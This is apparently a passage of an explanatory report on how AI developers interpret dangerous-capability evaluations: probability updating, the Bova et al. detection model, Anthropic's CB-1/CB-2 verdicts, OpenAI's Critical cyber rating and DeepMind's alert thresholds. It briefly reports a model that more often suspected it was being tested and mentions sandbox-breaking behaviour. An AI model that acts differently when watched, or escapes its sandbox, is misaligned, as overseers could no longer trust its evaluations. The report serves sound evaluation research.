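A count of passes also discards information, which an evaluator can keep by updating the odds after each test. A pass on one of these tests multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by 16 (80% divided by 5%), and a failure divides them by 4.75. Two passes and three failures multiply the odds by about 2.4, which raises the probability from a prior of 10% to 21%. This model would count as capable under the "any" rule but not under the other two rules for combining tests. A developer that acts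 on any probability above 10% would take precautions.

This calculation needs error rates that nobody has measured for most tests, so developers ask experts to judge the evidence as a whole. Experts can discount a test that models can pass using a known shortcut, notice that two tests share a weakness, and learn from transcripts why a model failed. They can also be biased toward the conclusion their employer wants. It helps if each expert gives a probability before hearing the others, and if the developer publishes the spread of these estimates.

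### What happens when the hard tests are missing

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of an evaluator who reports the highest level of danger that any test detects. It puts danger on a single scale, y, and orders the tests by the level they can detect. It assumes that an AI model always fails tests above its true level, yₜ, so the evaluator's estimate, ŷ, can be too low but never too high.

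How far it falls short depends on the test sensitivity rate, r(y), which describes how well the tests cover danger at level y. The probability that the estimate is no higher than y is

P(ŷ ≤ y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du)

with the integral running from y up to yₜ. The bias is the average estimate minus the true level.

Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 7, and a model's true level is 8. If r is 1 at every level, the average estimate is about 7, and the evaluator has a 63% chance (1 − e⁻¹) of detecting that the model has crossed the threshold. If there are no tests above level 6, the average estimate drops to about 5 and the chance of detection is zero.

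When the next model reaches level 9, the evaluator with the full set of tests estimates about 8 on average and detects that the model has crossed the threshold 86% of the time. The evaluator without hard tests still estimates 5. Its bias has grown from −3 to −4, but its results suggest that capability has not changed.

Bova and colleagues blame such gaps on uncertainty about how fast capabilities will grow and on competition between developers. They recommend investing in both tests near the current estimated frontier, to track steady progress, and tests for much more severe dangers, to limit how long a crossed threshold can go unnoticed.

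They concede that r is hard to estimate, so the model is more useful for comparing testing strategies than for correcting a particular score. The assumption that tests never produce false positives is also optimistic. With real graders, each added test is another chance for a false positive, so the highest level detected can overstate the danger. The "any" rule has the same problem, with a 23% false alarm rate.

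### Anthropic's chemical and biological determinations

In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 with biology benchmarks, expert red-teaming and trials of how much the model helped people plan how to acquire a weapon. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that the model helped enough to require ASL-3 safeguards, so it released the model with them. Under the three-way rule, the result was undecided, and Anthropic acted as if the capability was present.

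Anthropic adopted a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, the new version puts less emphasis on binary rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk.

The policy now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can substitute for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

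For Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic still reports numerical marks for the automated tests relevant to CB-1 and calls a result "notable" if it reaches the mark.

| Test | Mark for a notable result | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Long virology task 2 | above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
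| Evading DNA synthesis screening | all criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens by at least one method | 1 of 10 |

The model has the capability under the "any" rule but not under the "all" rule. Anthropic applied neither rule and concluded that the model "may cross" CB-1. The model's one clear failure was on the DNA test, which Anthropic has little confidence in and plans to drop. The test's automatic scoring can reject valid designs and accept ones that would not work, which is a good reason not to base the conclusion on that failure alone.

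Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1. It treats Mythos 5.1 as having the capability because the model is generally stronger than earlier models it treated the same way. This is a sensible precaution, but it extends one cautious decision to every stronger successor without anyone confirming the capability. The randomised trial of novices described earlier did not settle the question for mid-2025 models either.

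The CB-2 decision relied mostly on human judgment. Experts rated how much the model helped them on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert. Two chemistry experts gave it a 3, meaning comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0. The median rating among the biology experts was 2. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4.

In a separate exercise, five teams, each pairing biologists with specialists in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two teams had plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the generalists' plans, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic and Frontier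 Design Group, which ran the exercise together, agreed that the generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise.

This result seems to conflict with the finding that the model can't replace scarce experts, but both can be true. The exercise stopped at written plans, and a specialist in plant disease isn't necessarily one of the few world-leading experts that CB-2 describes. Five teams are also too few to measure a small gap. Anthropic gave more weight to weaknesses that reviewers had found elsewhere, including few new ideas, poor strategic judgement, and errors that non-expert users carried forward. It holds its judgement "with some uncertainty" and still restricted access to some biology research capabilities.

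The wording of CB-2 had changed by then. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording was about helping moderately resourced teams backed by experts, while the new wording requires the model to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, though its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the policy changes. A model that saved such a team months of work but could not replace a top specialist might have met the old wording but not the new one.

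### Claude Opus 5.5 and the models judged by comparison

Later in September, Anthropic (2026) released Claude Opus 5.5 and reached the same two verdicts. Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities because the model is about as capable as its predecessors in that respect. For CB-2, Anthropic found that the model performed much like Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Opus 5.5 struggled to produce original ideas and sometimes misrepresented research because it had relied on abstracts.

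Anthropic's published summary gives no scores for either biological verdict, but it does give one for AI research and development. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on a test built from engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved, and Anthropic believes a model able to replace its research staff would score 85%. The summary omits the number of problems, but even with only 20, a Wilson interval would run from about 35% to 75%, well below 85%, so sampling error is unlikely to matter. Readers still have to trust that 85% is the right threshold and that the elicitation was good enough.

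Anthropic judged two smaller models partly by comparing them with other models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is less capable than Opus 5.5 on most of Anthropic's tests. On the company's combined capability index, Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93 and Opus 5.5 scored 169.12. Since Opus 5.5 is below the higher thresholds, Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5.5 is also below them. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the company ran only automated biology tests.

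Relying on a comparison with a stronger model saves a great deal of expert time, but the inference is safe only if the weaker model is weaker at everything that matters to the threshold. Haiku 5.5 outperformed both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of a test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic checked whether the model could use its predictions to design new sequences and found that it struggled to do so. Without that check, a lower average score would have been weak evidence for the inference.

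In November 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and again found that it fell short of CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's review of the system card, quotes the main results. No plan from the expert exercises scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The reviewer agrees with the verdict but asks what higher number would have changed it.

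Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. It also weakens a finding that a capability is absent, since adequate elicitation requires the model to perform as well in a test as it would elsewhere.

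### OpenAI's move from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. Particle News reports that a model at the High level could produce working attacks on previously unknown flaws or help with stealthy intrusions into companies. The success rate on OpenAI's hacking challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. OpenAI warned that upcoming models might reach High and tightened access controls in response to the trend, before it had found that a particular model had reached that level.

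The rating of GPT-6 Astra took less than four weeks to settle. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and several days of internal evaluations.

On 1 September, after gathering more evidence, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. With suitable tools and access, a model at the Critical level can discover new vulnerabilities and turn them into attacks on many well-defended systems without needing a human to direct it at every stage.

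The August announcement corresponds to "undecided" and the September one to "present". Publishing the first warned outsiders earlier than a rule with only two outcomes would have. OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections two days after the second announcement, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). On 22 and 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added notes to the system card about alignment tests and a new line of agents, but did not change the Critical rating.

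For both conclusions, OpenAI names the kinds of evidence it used but gives no score or cut-off. The definition is part of the difficulty, because evaluators have to decide how many systems count as "many", how well protected they must be and how much human guidance is too much. Two evaluators with the same transcripts could answer differently. This matters less for the September verdict than it would have if OpenAI had judged the capability absent, because the company chose the more burdensome rating for its own product.

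### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind builds caution into the test by basing its alert thresholds on the safety buffer described earlier. Reaching a threshold is therefore a reason to investigate and prepare safeguards, even though the model may still lack the capability.

The size of the buffer should depend on how quickly models improve between evaluations. Suppose the 28% cut-off marked a dangerous level, new models gained two percentage points a month and the evaluator tested every six months. A model could gain 12 points before the next test, so the alert threshold should be no higher than 16%. The model in case A, at 20%, would trigger the alert while its formal verdict remained undecided. If improvement sped up to four points a month, a model could go from below the alert threshold to above the cut-off between tests.

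To interpret an alert, a reader needs to know the score that triggers it, the estimated distance to the dangerous level, and the date of the next test. Without these, the reader can't tell whether the model is far from the dangerous level or has nearly reached it.

### Connecting results to conclusions

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, say that developers' reports often don't explain how they ran an evaluation, what the results were or how they informed the judgement about the model. Readers may be unable to tell whether a low score reflects a weak model, weak elicitation or safeguards active during the test. The reviewer of Mythos 5.2 describes Anthropic's process as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes", but says the resulting decisions are mostly good.

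Developers judge the evidence as a whole partly because the strongest models exceed many of the old pass marks, so a pass no longer separates dangerous models from merely capable ones. Anthropic argues that making a weapon takes many steps, any of which can fail, and that a single prompt and response can't capture this. It also spends less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold once the safeguards for that threshold are in place. Detailed results could also help someone misuse the model.

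McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM, a reporting standard, with 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Under STREAM, developers should report the threat that a test is relevant to, how evaluators built and graded it, how they elicited the model's capabilities, how the model performed and the human baseline. They should also state which results, if any, would rule a capability in or out. They can give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body.

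The last part of the standard is about interpretation. This is how an evaluator might meet it in case A:

| What STREAM asks for | Possible answer for the bug-fixing model |
|---|---|
| The overall conclusion and the evidence for it | Undecided: 10 of 50 repairs, with an interval of 11% to 33% around a cut-off of 28% |
| Results that would have contradicted the conclusion, and whether the evaluator registered them in advance | At least 21 repairs for present, or at most 7 with adequate elicitation for absent; registered before testing |
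| Predictions about performance in the near future | 24% to 32% within a year, if software improves as it did for earlier models |
| Time allowed for interpretation before deployment | Two weeks |
| Notable disagreements | Some experts prefer a cut-off of 35%, which lies above the whole interval |

The second row is the most demanding because it exposes a developer to being proved wrong. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM assesses the quality of reporting, not the evaluation itself or the interpretation of risk, so weak evidence can still meet it. The first version concentrates on chemical and biological benchmarks and gives only preliminary guidance on studies of how much a model helps people. Anthropic's CB-2 verdicts rest largely on expert red-teaming, so a developer could follow the standard closely for its benchmarks and still document the decisive evidence poorly.

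When a developer publishes the condition behind a determination, outsiders can challenge it with evidence, as happened with Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below that threshold for two reasons, one of which was that it saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress attributable to AI. When Anthropic reached the same verdict for Mythos 5.2, thezvi objected that METR had just estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times at the company, and possibly as much as 3.

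METR's figure doesn't prove Anthropic wrong, because it was for a different internal model, though one the reviewer considers reasonably close in capability. But a range that extends from below a cut-off of 2 to well above it would be undecided under the three-way rule, and Anthropic would need further evidence to conclude confidently that the capability is absent. Nobody could make the same argument about CB-2, because Anthropic has not said what feasibility score would have counted as crossing it.
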